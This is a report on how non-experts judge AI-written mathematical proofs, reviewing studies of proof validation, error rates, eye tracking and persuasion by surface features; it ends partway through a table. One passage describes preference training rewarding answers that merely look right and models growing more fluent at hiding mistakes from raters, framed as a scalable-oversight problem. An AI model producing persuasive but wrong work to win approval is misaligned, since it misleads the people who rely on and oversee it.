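# How non-experts judge AI-written mathematical proofs and whether they can detect errors

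## What checking a proof means, and who counts as a non-expert

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement, the theorem, must be true if certain starting assumptions are true. Mathematicians have mostly written proofs for one another, and when a proof looked doubtful, a colleague in the same field could look for the mistake. AI systems now write proofs too, some at research level, and produce them faster than mathematicians can read them. Many of the people who rate, rely on or share these proofs could not check them in full. How well they can tell a good proof from a bad one depends on what checking involves.

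### Why written proofs leave steps out

The strictest definition of a proof goes back about a century, to the mathematician David Hilbert. Nesterov (2026) restates it in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a list of statements ending with the theorem, and each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then this statement". Checking such a list takes patience but no understanding, and a computer can do it. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish an article in this form.

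Writing out every step of a proof would make it impractically long. Hales, in *Formal Proof*, cites a calculation for the system of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who tried to rebuild mathematics from set theory. Writing the number 1 in that system's basic symbols takes more than 4 trillion of them. So mathematicians skip routine steps and assume much background. Saunders Mac Lane, whom Hamami (2019) quotes in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, described a proof in practice as a sketch, detailed enough that turning it into a formal proof would be routine. A formal proof here is one written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, compare the two kinds of proof for one recent result, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The ordinary proof runs to about 13,000 words and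 has 17 labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910.

The "Standard View," as DeDeo and Duede call it, is that an informal proof is correct when a complete formal proof underlies it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) disagree, arguing in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem deserves belief only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work. The dispute changes little for readers of a proof in ordinary prose, because on either view someone has to fill in what the author left out.

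When a proof leaves something out, it is usually a warrant, the reason a line follows from earlier ones. For example, in the step "n² is even, so n is even", the warrant is that the square of an odd number is always odd. A reader who knows this supplies it without noticing, but other readers must work it out or take the step on trust.

*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) also distinguishes gaps where the author worked through the steps but left them out, because the intended audience would not need them, from gaps where the author never fully verified the steps. The two look the same on paper, and only a reader who can fill the gap can tell which kind it is. Human authors normally skip the easy parts, which at least gives readers a hint, but AI systems do not reliably follow this convention. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, had expert referees grade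 39 AI solutions in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees repeatedly complained about solutions that laid out routine parts in meticulous detail but treated the hardest steps too briefly, sometimes with no more than an appeal to "standard arguments".

Graders therefore need a rule for which omissions to forgive. Under the policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a gap is critical when the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. Typos, routine algebra and well-known theorems stated without proof are all acceptable. The rule is sensible, but a grader who is not a competent reader cannot apply it.

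### A true theorem can have a bad proof

Knowing that a theorem is true doesn't tell you whether an argument for it is correct. DeDeo and Duede give a short example, an attempt to prove that there is no largest prime number (a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself). Suppose there were a largest prime, N, and let M be the product of all the numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, since each leaves a remainder of 1. Therefore M is a prime larger than N, which contradicts the assumption.

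The theorem is true, and Euclid proved it with nearly this argument, but the step "therefore M is prime" is a problem. When N = 5, the product is 120, so M is 121, which is 11 × 11. It follows only that M has a prime factor larger than N, which is enough to prove the theorem. A reader could defend the original step by arguing that if no prime exceeded N, a composite M would need a prime factor no larger than N, and it has none. But the written argument doesn't give this reason, and the checker has to decide whether leaving it out is an error or a fair omission.

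AI systems produce the same thing on harder material. *Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III* (CMS Notes, 2026) gives an example about lattices, ordered sets in which any two elements have a "join" just above them and a "meet" just below. A lattice is distributive if meets spread over joins much as multiplication spreads over addition. ChatGPT was asked to prove that a certain condition makes a finite lattice distributive, which is true. The first displayed equation in its answer spread a meet over a join, so the proof assumed the property it was supposed to establish. The outline still looked standard, and no line was obviously false.

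Correct final answers can mislead in a similar way. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but doing the same in 26/64 gives 2/4, which is wrong. A grader with an answer key would pass the first calculation without testing the method. An answer key can't help with a proof, because the question already states the conclusion and any attempt, good or bad, can end with it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI drew the same contrast with short-answer mathematics and said that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

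### Validation, and the people who attempt it

The mathematics educators Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, use "argument" for a text that may or may not prove its theorem and "proof" for one that does. Proof validation is reading an argument to decide whether it proves the stated theorem. By their account, validation is often much longer and more complex than the text. The reader asks and answers questions, looks up definitions and builds small proofs of steps the author skipped. Toward the end, the reader may condense the whole argument into a single train of thought to check whether it is coherent.

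Validating a proof is different from writing or understanding one. A person can understand the general idea of an argument and still miss an incorrect step. Stylianides and Stylianides (2024), in *Important mathematical competences for students in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, treat the three as separate competences and argue that when ChatGPT writes the proof, the student still has to understand and validate it.

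Selden and Selden describe how mathematicians settle whether a proof is correct without writing a formal proof. In their experience, two mathematicians who disagree will go through the argument together, expanding it until they either agree on the fuller version or find a mistake that neither can fix. They did not measure this, but studies of proof checking rely on something like it, because they score other readers against what experts concluded.

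In this report, a non-expert is a reader who lacks the knowledge to check every step of the proof at hand. This includes laypeople, who may not be able to read the notation and so can judge only by surface features, meaning those visible without following the logic, such as length, layout, tone and the author's name. It also includes paid raters, whom companies hire to judge AI output. They may know a lot of mathematics or very little, and they typically work to instructions and a time limit. Students know many of the definitions and can follow some of the steps, but they are still learning what a proof has to do. A mathematician from another field also counts, because they know what a valid argument looks like but cannot say whether a result the proof calls "well known" is well known, or even true.

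Whether a reader counts as an expert depends on the proof. An undergraduate is expert enough to check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Hales, a professional mathematician, wrote that getting through a 1,728-page geometry proof in a year would be good luck. Organizers of AI tests take this into account when they choose graders. First Proof asked each problem's author to suggest referees from that problem's field. In *RMA* (2026), an experiment with AI agents for research mathematics, mathematicians graded solutions within their areas of expertise, but could still answer "inconclusive" when they could not establish a specialized claim with reasonable confidence.

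### Measuring how well someone judges

A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that the judge calls correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that the judge calls wrong. "Percent correct", the share of all proofs that the judge classifies correctly, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of proofs that are correct. The two error rates don't depend on it. In the invented counts below, four judges each see the same 100 proofs, of which 90 are correct.

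| Judge | 90 correct proofs: accepts / rejects / unsure | 10 wrong proofs: accepts / rejects / unsure | Percent correct | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 45 / 45 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully | 72 / 18 / 0 | 2 / 8 / 0 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Is often unsure | 49 / 1 / 40 | 1 / 1 / 8 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

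The judge who accepts everything scores ten points higher than the careful reader but catches no errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the same 90% figure, and scores judges on a scale that gives wrong answers as much weight as correct ones. A simple version of such a scale averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The careful reader then gets 80%, while the coin and the judge who accepts everything both get 50%. Chance performance means accepting wrong proofs just as often as correct ones, however often that is.

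The base rate also affects how likely an accepted proof is to be correct. Of the 74 proofs the careful reader accepts from this pile, 72 (97%) are correct. If only 10 proofs in 100 were correct, the same reader, judging just as accurately, would accept 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 31% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

"Unsure" answers complicate the scoring further. The last judge gave 52 verdicts and got 50 of them right, which is 96% accuracy if the unsure answers are dropped and 50% if they count as misses. Both of this judge's error rates look better than the careful reader's, yet the judge rejected only one wrong proof out of ten. "Unsure" may still be the most useful answer a non-expert can give if it sends the proof to someone who can check it. But a study that allows it has to report how often people used it, and on which proofs.

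### What AI systems prove now, and what hangs on the verdicts

By late 2026, AI systems are producing many proofs, and many of them are good. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that the best of five systems had solved 9 of 10 unpublished research problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 7 without any added software. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% and solutions of special cases at another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42%, so people still had to check much of the work by reading it. Four days after the release, three proofs had been removed and fourteen others had needed repairs, a rate of repair that Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Why mathematicians must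 rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that only a computer can check that proof in full.

Developers train models partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better, so judges who cannot see errors will end up rewarding answers that merely look right. Zhu and colleagues found a hint of this in a small open model, Tulu 3.1, on grade-school word problems. They looked at wrong answers that had fooled raters who saw only the answer. When raters also saw the model's reasoning, they caught 72% of the wrong answers it gave before preference training and 60% of those it gave after. The raters were language models standing in for people. The researchers suggest that greater fluency hid the mistakes, but they did not test this separately. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer checks them. Prose proofs still face it, and checking them is part of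 what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people could not fully check unaided.

Verdicts on proofs also determine benchmark scores. In First Proof's June round, at least two referees reported on each solution. Each solution then received one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and the top two counted as a pass. Because there were only ten problems, one mistaken verdict can change a system's pass rate by ten percentage points.

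Most members of the public who hear of an AI proof will never open it, so they rely on someone else's verdict, sometimes the company's own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used solved problems as marketing, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns that press releases now reach the public before mathematicians can evaluate the work. It urges policymakers to consult experts instead.

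### The evidence that exists, and the study that does not

Research on how well people check proofs comes from three sources. Mathematics educators have watched students read short arguments by human authors, as in Selden and Selden's early study of eight undergraduates. AI researchers have had contractors and students judge AI answers to school and competition problems. Experts have graded complete AI proofs, as in First Proof. The education studies cover novices but not AI writing, the AI researchers' studies mostly use problems with a final answer, and the expert grading involves no non-experts.

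As of December 2026, there appears to be no controlled study in which lay readers grade complete AI-written proofs. The closest is the human part of Zhu and colleagues' work, in which 19 undergraduates judged AI answers to 40 competition-style problems. The students were hardly laypeople, since all had passed a placement test in mathematics and reading. Their task was to judge whether the answer was right, which is easier than deciding whether an argument proves a theorem.

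Other work is closely related. *Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* (2025) surveyed and interviewed students about how they use and view AI, but did not measure whether their judgments were correct. A student research talk, UWEC CERCA's *An analysis of AI generated proof and student proof validation* (2025), examined whether knowing that ChatGPT wrote an argument changes students' view of its validity, but according to its abstract, the talk would present only initial survey findings. *The Ghost in the Theorem*, a classroom report with no comparison group, describes a PhD course in which students had to check AI-written proofs, some of them wrong.

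The missing study would need AI-written proofs that experts had already graded, including enough wrong ones to estimate a false acceptance rate. Some of that material is public, since First Proof publishes its AI solutions with the referees' reports.

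## How readers check a proof, and where novices go wrong

The evidence in this section comes from students and mathematicians reading human-written arguments, mostly short ones at an early undergraduate level. Novices and experts often judged the same arguments, so we can see what the experts did differently.

### Checking a single step

Suppose a proof has established that a number n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and the next line is "so n is not a perfect square". Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, say the reader must now notice that the line needs a warrant, infer which warrant the author had in mind, and judge whether it is correct. Their description follows earlier work by Keith Weber and Alcock.

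Here the warrant is that no perfect square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A reader can check this with a little algebra. Since n is odd, it could only be the square of an odd number. Every odd number is 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1. That is 1 more than a multiple of 4, so the remainder is always 1 and the step holds.

Readers can fail at any of the three. Selden and Selden count it as an error to read a line without agreeing or disagreeing with it, even if the line is true, because the reader hasn't tested it. Inferring the warrant matters most when a reader wants to reject a step. A reader who accepts the step can supply any reason that works, but Inglis and Alcock point out that a reader who rejects it should first find the author's own reason.

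Readers need the last task, judging the warrant, to find the error in one of Inglis and Alcock's test arguments. The theorem is that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The argument starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Their product plus 4 also leaves remainder 1, and none of them divides it. The next step is the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This would give another such prime, contradicting the assumption and proving the theorem. But the claim is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor, 3, does not. The theorem is true and the rest of the logic is fine, so a reader who doesn't check that claim will find nothing wrong. Eight of the 18 first-year students in the experiment accepted the argument, and none of the 12 mathematicians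 did.

Mathematicians don't always check proofs this fully, though. Weber, in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged four student arguments and up to four harder ones. All the arguments were in number theory, which none of the eight specialized in. Between them they encountered 225 statements that a reader could reasonably question. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They hesitated over the other 77, then found some reason to accept them. Only 15 of those reasons amounted to a small proof, while 33 were informal explanations and 19 rested on examples.

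The perfect-square step above comes from this study. One mathematician did the algebra. Another worked out the remainders for the squares of 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw only 0s and 1s, tried 24 and moved on.

This resembles the habit that teachers try to break in students, who learn early that examples don't prove a general claim, but the experts seemed to choose their examples better. Weber notes that their searches for counterexamples never appeared random. One mathematician had to judge whether every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by some power of 2 (counting 1 as a power of 2). He tried powers of 2 first, then odd numbers, then an even number that isn't a power of 2. These examples don't prove the claim, but they cover the kinds of number for which it might have failed. Someone who knew less about whole numbers might have learned less from just as many examples.

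### Checking the whole argument

A reader also has to check that the lines together prove the theorem. Selden and Selden use the term "proof framework" for the opening and closing that a proof of a given theorem should have. Their example is the theorem that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. A direct proof opens by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and closes by concluding that n is. A proof can also open by supposing that n is *not* a multiple of 3 and close by concluding that n² isn't either, which is logically equivalent. But if it opens by supposing that n is a multiple of 3 and closes by concluding that n² is, it proves the converse, which is a different theorem.

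A reader can write down the framework without knowing what every term in the theorem means, so many readers who could not check the steps should be able to do this check.

Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians looked at a proof's structure before checking individual lines, mostly by asking what the proof assumed. One read the first line of an argument and remarked that it was a proof by contradiction. Another saw an argument begin with odd numbers and looked down the page to make sure it also covered even numbers. Several said they generally read through a proof for the overall argument before checking the details.

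Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements to test whether they skim a proof before reading it closely. Someone who skims first should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians had spent half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at it, and the students about two-thirds. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it closely, but her recorded eye movements didn't match that description.

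The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The first line or two of a short argument usually show its method, so a reader can check the structure while reading from top to bottom, without skimming. Inglis and Alcock also acknowledge that the arguments in their study may have been too short to need an overview, and they leave open whether mathematicians skim research papers.

### Four lines that prove the wrong theorem

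Selden and Selden collected four student attempts at the theorem about multiples of 3. One of them is correct. If n is not a multiple of 3, it must be 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. The square of the first is 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, and the square of the second is 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both are 1 more than a multiple of 3, so n² is not a multiple of 3 either.

The attempt that they label Proof (d) is shorter and, at first sight, tidier. Lightly paraphrased, it goes:

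1. Let n be a positive whole number whose square is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m, where m is a positive whole number.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, which shows that m is a multiple of 3.

Line 1 opens the way a direct proof should. Line 2 is true, and it looks like the definition of a multiple of 3 (3 times some whole number) written in symbols. The algebra in line 3 is correct. Line 4 contains a slip, because m need not be a multiple of 3 (if n is 3, then m is 1). Selden and Selden think the student probably meant n², and a generous reader would make that correction and keep reading.

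The main problem is that the student uses the theorem to get line 2, when the theorem is what they were supposed to prove. Line 1 states only that n² is a multiple of 3, and concluding that n is one too requires the theorem. From line 2 onwards, the student starts with n being a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is too. With the slip corrected, this is a valid proof of the converse.

Replacing 3 with 4 throughout shows why that matters. Line 2 becomes n = 4m, line 3 becomes n² = 16m² = 4(4m²), and every equation is still correct. But the same four lines now "prove" a false theorem, since 36 is a multiple of 4 and its square root, 6, is not.

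A reader can catch this error either by looking for a warrant at line 2, where there is none, or by comparing the framework with the theorem and noticing that the argument never reaches n. One of Weber's mathematicians rejected Proof (d) almost as soon as he saw line 2, complaining, "you're assuming the conclusion".

### Eight students, 32 judgments

The eight undergraduates in Selden and Selden's study were majoring in mathematics or training to teach it in secondary schools. They were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs, and they made up the whole class. In interviews of about an hour, each student was given a sheet of basic facts about multiples of 3 and first tried to prove the theorem, which two managed to do. All eight then judged the four attempts one at a time, and afterwards went through all four again. The researchers identified four points at which students gave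 a verdict on each argument, and "unsure" was acceptable at all but the last.

Of the 32 first judgments, 15 were correct, which Selden and Selden give as 46%. By the end, 26 were correct, or 81%. Proof (d) was the hardest at first, when only two students judged it correctly, but seven did by the end.

The first judgments in Selden and Selden's study don't establish whether the students were guessing or could do better than guess. Selden and Selden wrote that on an ordinary test, with nobody encouraging them to think again, the students would probably have done about as well by chance. Later papers, including Weber's and Inglis and Alcock's, repeat that the students performed at chance level. But nine of the 32 first judgments were "unsure", which isn't a possible result of a coin toss. Of the other 23, 15 were right, or 65%. Tossing a coin would give a result at least that good about one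 time in ten even if the 23 judgments were independent, and they weren't, because the same eight students made them.

In all eight wrong verdicts on the first reading, students accepted a flawed argument, so the false acceptance rate was 8 out of 24, or a third. Nobody rejected the valid proof, although three students were unsure about it, so the false rejection rate was zero.

The improvement to 81% also needs careful interpretation, because the interviewer taught the students' course and treated the sessions partly as teaching. The interviewer never revealed which arguments were proofs, but answered questions, agreed to small corrections and kept asking students to explain themselves. One student, KC, read Proof (d) aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After several questions about her reasons, she was silent for 30 seconds and then changed her mind. At first she objected only that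 the argument ended with m instead of n. After the interviewer asked where m had come from, she saw that the argument had started in the wrong place.

No comparison group reread the arguments alone, so the final figure describes students with an instructor beside them. Someone reading a proof at home is closer to the students' situation at the first reading. More time also doesn't guarantee a better result. One student spent 15 minutes on the first argument, Proof (a), and concluded that it was a proof apart from a problem of notation.

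Most of the errors students found were what Selden and Selden call local. The second line of Proof (a), for example, has four such mistakes, including writing an odd number as 3n + 1 and using n for two different numbers. None of them affects the outcome, because the next line only restates an earlier assumption. Most of the students spent a long time trying to make sense of the second line and didn't seem to notice that it was irrelevant. They rarely commented on structure. Only two students correctly said that Proof (d) proved the converse, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves.

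The students said they read proofs step by step, checked that everything had support, and reread. Several said they tried examples, though few did so in the interviews. But many of their verdicts seemed to depend on whether the argument made sense to them. One student rejected Proof (c) because she didn't understand the reasoning. This led her to the right verdict, since the attempt jumps from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. She then accepted Proof (d) because she found it the easiest of the four to understand. She may well have understood it, but it proves a different statement.

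### The same arguments under an eye tracker

Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments, plus two others, to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Participants read alone on a screen, for as long as they liked, while hidden cameras tracked their eyes. They then had to choose "valid" or "invalid". This is a better test of what students can do unaided, because no interviewer prompted them and they couldn't answer "unsure".

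| Student attempt | Main fault | Selden and Selden, first verdicts: accept / reject / unsure | Selden and Selden, final verdicts: accept / reject | Inglis and Alcock's students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof (a) | Last step doesn't follow, and many local errors | 3 / 4 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 9 of 18 |
| Proof (b) | None | 5 / 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 11 of 18 |
| Proof (c) | Gives no reason for the key step | 1 / 4 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 4 of 18 |
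| Proof (d) | Argues for the converse | 4 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 7 | 11 of 18 |

Three of the six arguments had clear mistakes: Proof (a), Proof (d) and the one about primes. The mathematicians rejected these three in all 36 of their verdicts, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 (52%). The students accepted Proof (b), the valid argument, 61% of the time, the same rate as for Proof (d). They were therefore close to chance at telling valid arguments from flawed ones, although this comparison is limited because it relies on a single valid argument, and the mathematicians did not all agree about that one.

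Students in both studies distrusted proof (c) most, yet it is arguably closer to a proof than (d). Its missing warrant is the standard theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians recognized this, and they struggled to decide whether a student could leave it unstated. Adding one sentence would repair (c), whereas (d) needs a new argument. Students may have found the gap in (c) easier to see because in (d) a line of correct algebra follows the bad step and obscures it.

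The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in how long they read, but students spent 55% of their time on formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent roughly six minutes on formulae over the whole experiment, so the difference came from the mathematicians spending longer on the words. Words such as "suppose", "since" and "therefore" express most of the logic in a proof.

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than students did, 79 times per argument against 53. Nearly all the extra movement was between neighboring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, so for the argument about primes they counted how often a reader went from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, and students 5.0 more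 times. Six of the eight transitions needed a warrant, so some difference would have appeared even if people had looked back at random. But the gap between the groups would be expected if mathematicians were working harder to connect the lines.

The students did look back more where there was something to justify. Inglis and Alcock suggest that students may notice when a warrant is missing but not try very hard to find it. Eye tracking can't settle this because it records where people look, not what they are thinking or whether they find the warrant. The sample was also small and came from one university.

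### How much of the gap is skill

According to Inglis and Alcock, a separate study that Weber published in 2010 found that few successful mathematics students accepted a few examples as a proof, but many accepted invalid arguments that were deductive in form. Not knowing what a proof is therefore probably doesn't explain the results above. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis write in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* that the students didn't check whether an argument's assumptions were appropriate, and that they asked whether each statement was correct without asking what principle it followed from. A reader like that would easily miss the error in proof (d), because the line that invalidates it is a true statement.

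Novices also seem to go wrong partly because they put in too little effort. Hodds and colleagues describe 2009 work by Weber in which students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument. Some didn't think it was their job to clear up a point that confused them, and some were willing to accept an argument after finding a logical flaw in it.

If the trouble lies in how students read, changing their reading habits should help, and self-explanation training tries to do this. It began with research on physics textbooks in the 1980s, which found that the better students explained the text to themselves as they read, adding connections that weren't on the page. For proofs, the training is a booklet that takes about 20 minutes. According to a guide from Loughborough University, students learn to question their understanding of each statement and to relate it to other statements and to what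 they already know. The booklet also teaches them to tell a real explanation from a paraphrase, or from a remark that only monitors their own progress (such as "OK, I get this").

Hodds and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, trained students explained proofs better and scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average trained student above about 83% of the untrained ones. In the second, trained students moved their attention around a proof more often, as mathematicians did compared with students in the eye-tracking study. In the third, 15 minutes with the booklet during a lecture improved comprehension, and the effect persisted.

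This is a large effect for such a small intervention, but the tests measured comprehension rather than validation. The two overlap, since some comprehension questions ask, for example, why a line follows from earlier ones. But a student explaining a proof normally assumes that an explanation exists. Trying to explain a bad proof might expose the gap, or it might lead the student to invent a plausible reason for a step that has none. Inglis and Alcock thought such training could plausibly improve validation, but higher comprehension scores don't show that it does.

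*Recognition of a Mathematical Proof*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, offers some weaker evidence on validation itself. It compared students from inquiry-based mathematics courses with students from other courses. The inquiry-based group assessed validity slightly better and more often recognized an invalid proof structure in a number theory argument, but the differences weren't consistent across similar problems.

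An alternative to training readers is to write proofs that require less work from them. Inglis and Alcock suggest stating more warrants explicitly, so that readers only have to judge them, but warn that readers with nothing to work out may think less about the text. Something like this happened with "e-Proofs", computer presentations that added highlighting and spoken explanations to a proof. Hodds and colleagues report that students who used them retained less than students who spent the same time with the plain text.

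Reading habits can't explain the whole gap. The multiples-of-3 theorem is an unusually favorable case for that explanation, because a fact sheet gave the students all the mathematics they needed. Their improvement from 15 correct judgments to 26 came mostly from thinking again, and the converse error in Proof (d) takes very little subject knowledge to spot. The false claim about primes also takes little knowledge to refute, since anyone who thinks to test it on 5 and then 9 will find a counterexample.

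Knowledge matters more with harder material. Weber recounts an earlier study in which he and Alcock gave 13 mathematics majors a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of the six had a valid mathematical reason, so counting verdicts alone would have overstated how well the students checked the proof.

The mathematicians in Weber's study were skilled at reading proofs but were working outside their specialty. One of the harder arguments was a correct proof from a mathematics journal, and four of the eight could not tell whether a particular statement in it was justified. Three declined to give a verdict, and the fourth called the proof "probably valid" but said he would need more time to be sure. Their skill helped them find the exact statement they couldn't verify, but it didn't make up for the knowledge they lacked.

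## Judging by notation, length, confidence and source

Readers who cannot verify a step can still judge a proof by surface features such as notation, length, tone and the author's name. Researchers have measured how much these features sway people, but often using material other than proofs. In the work below, school pupils, trainee teachers, undergraduates and mathematicians judged mathematical arguments, nearly all written by humans, while other adults rated research abstracts and AI answers to quiz questions. The only participants tested on machine-written proofs were blog readers in 2013, who were asked to guess the author.

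### Notation and format

School pupils treat algebra as a sign of a good proof. In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds. Algebraic arguments were popular when pupils chose the one that would get the best mark. For their own use, pupils preferred arguments that they could evaluate and found convincing, which ruled algebra out. The most successful pupils wrote their own proofs in everyday language. The pupils' preferences don't show that algebra made anyone accept a wrong argument.

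In *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, Martin and Harel (1989) asked 101 trainee primary-school teachers in a second-year university mathematics course to judge several arguments for each of two statements, one familiar and one unfamiliar. An incorrect deductive argument convinced 38% of the trainees when the statement was familiar and 52% when it was unfamiliar. More than 60% accepted a correct deductive argument, so correctness made less difference than one would hope.

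The trainees may have judged the argument by its form, but they may also have read it properly and missed the mistake. More than half also accepted an argument that only gave examples, which doesn't look like a deductive proof. *What is proof and what is its role in mathematics?*, from the Mathematical Association of America, offers a more direct sign of judging by form. Citing Martin and Harel, it reports that many trainee teachers believe a geometry argument must be in two columns to be a proof, with statements on the left and reasons on the right. This layout makes the author give a reason for every statement, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons are correct.

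The cleanest test of the effect of notation changed nothing else in the text, although the text was not a proof. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed each participant two published abstracts, one about food-sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about job seekers with criminal records. One of the two ended with an extra sentence, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

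In Eriksson's experiment, 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of research from 0 to 100 based on abstracts. On average, they rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in fields such as education. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it was −1.3, indistinguishable from zero. Eriksson also counts medicine among the unaffected fields, but the 16 participants with medical degrees rated the abstract with the equation 3 points higher, and they were too few to show whether the equation affected people in that field.

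The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. The scientists presumably resisted it because they could see that the equation was meaningless, but Eriksson did not test this, and people with science degrees differ from the others in more than their mathematical training.

It is unclear how much of this applies to proofs. An equation is unusual in an abstract about food-sharing, but nearly every proof contains notation, so readers can't distinguish proofs by whether they contain it. An experiment could instead vary the amount of notation in a proof, but none of these studies did. The eye-tracking study found that students spend more of their reading time on formulae than mathematicians do, but this doesn't show that students trust formulae more.

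### Longer and more confident explanations

The best experiment on length and tone used AI-written answers to exam and trivia questions, not proofs. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 adults in the United States, most without expertise in the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions, with an AI model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

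In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and rated how likely each answer was to be right. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants had rated the right one higher 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but participants got little of it from the explanations.

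For the second experiment, the researchers had the models produce nine versions of each explanation. The wording ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and the length from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation, typically 115 words for GPT-3.5. The answer stayed the same. Participants thought it more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. The statistical evidence for both effects was strong.

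The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants ranked the right answer ahead of the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also picked an answer themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

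Extra length can be more useful in a proof than in a quiz answer. A proof may be longer because it states justifications that a shorter version leaves out, and a student might reasonably prefer it for that reason. But the added justifications help only readers who check them. A reader who can't check them is in much the same position as the quiz participants.

### A well-known author

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested the effect of authorship using real mathematics. In three online experiments, 475 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates rated how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw each argument's source.

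Two of the four arguments were informal. In one, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argues that the decimal digits of π probably contain a million sevens in a row, because the digits behave as if they were random, but he acknowledges that this is not a proof. The other is a picture that J. E. Littlewood offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about repeatedly applying a function. The remaining two were ordinary written proofs, one from an undergraduate textbook and a harder one by George Pólya.

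| Argument | Mathematicians, first experiment: without → with the source | Mathematicians, second experiment | Mathematicians, third experiment | Undergraduates, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers on the digits of π | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 | 46.1 → 50.8 |
| Littlewood's picture | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 | 40.8 → 34.3 |
| Textbook proof | 82.2 → 80.3 | not used | 90.4 → 83.9 | 74.1 → 75.0 |
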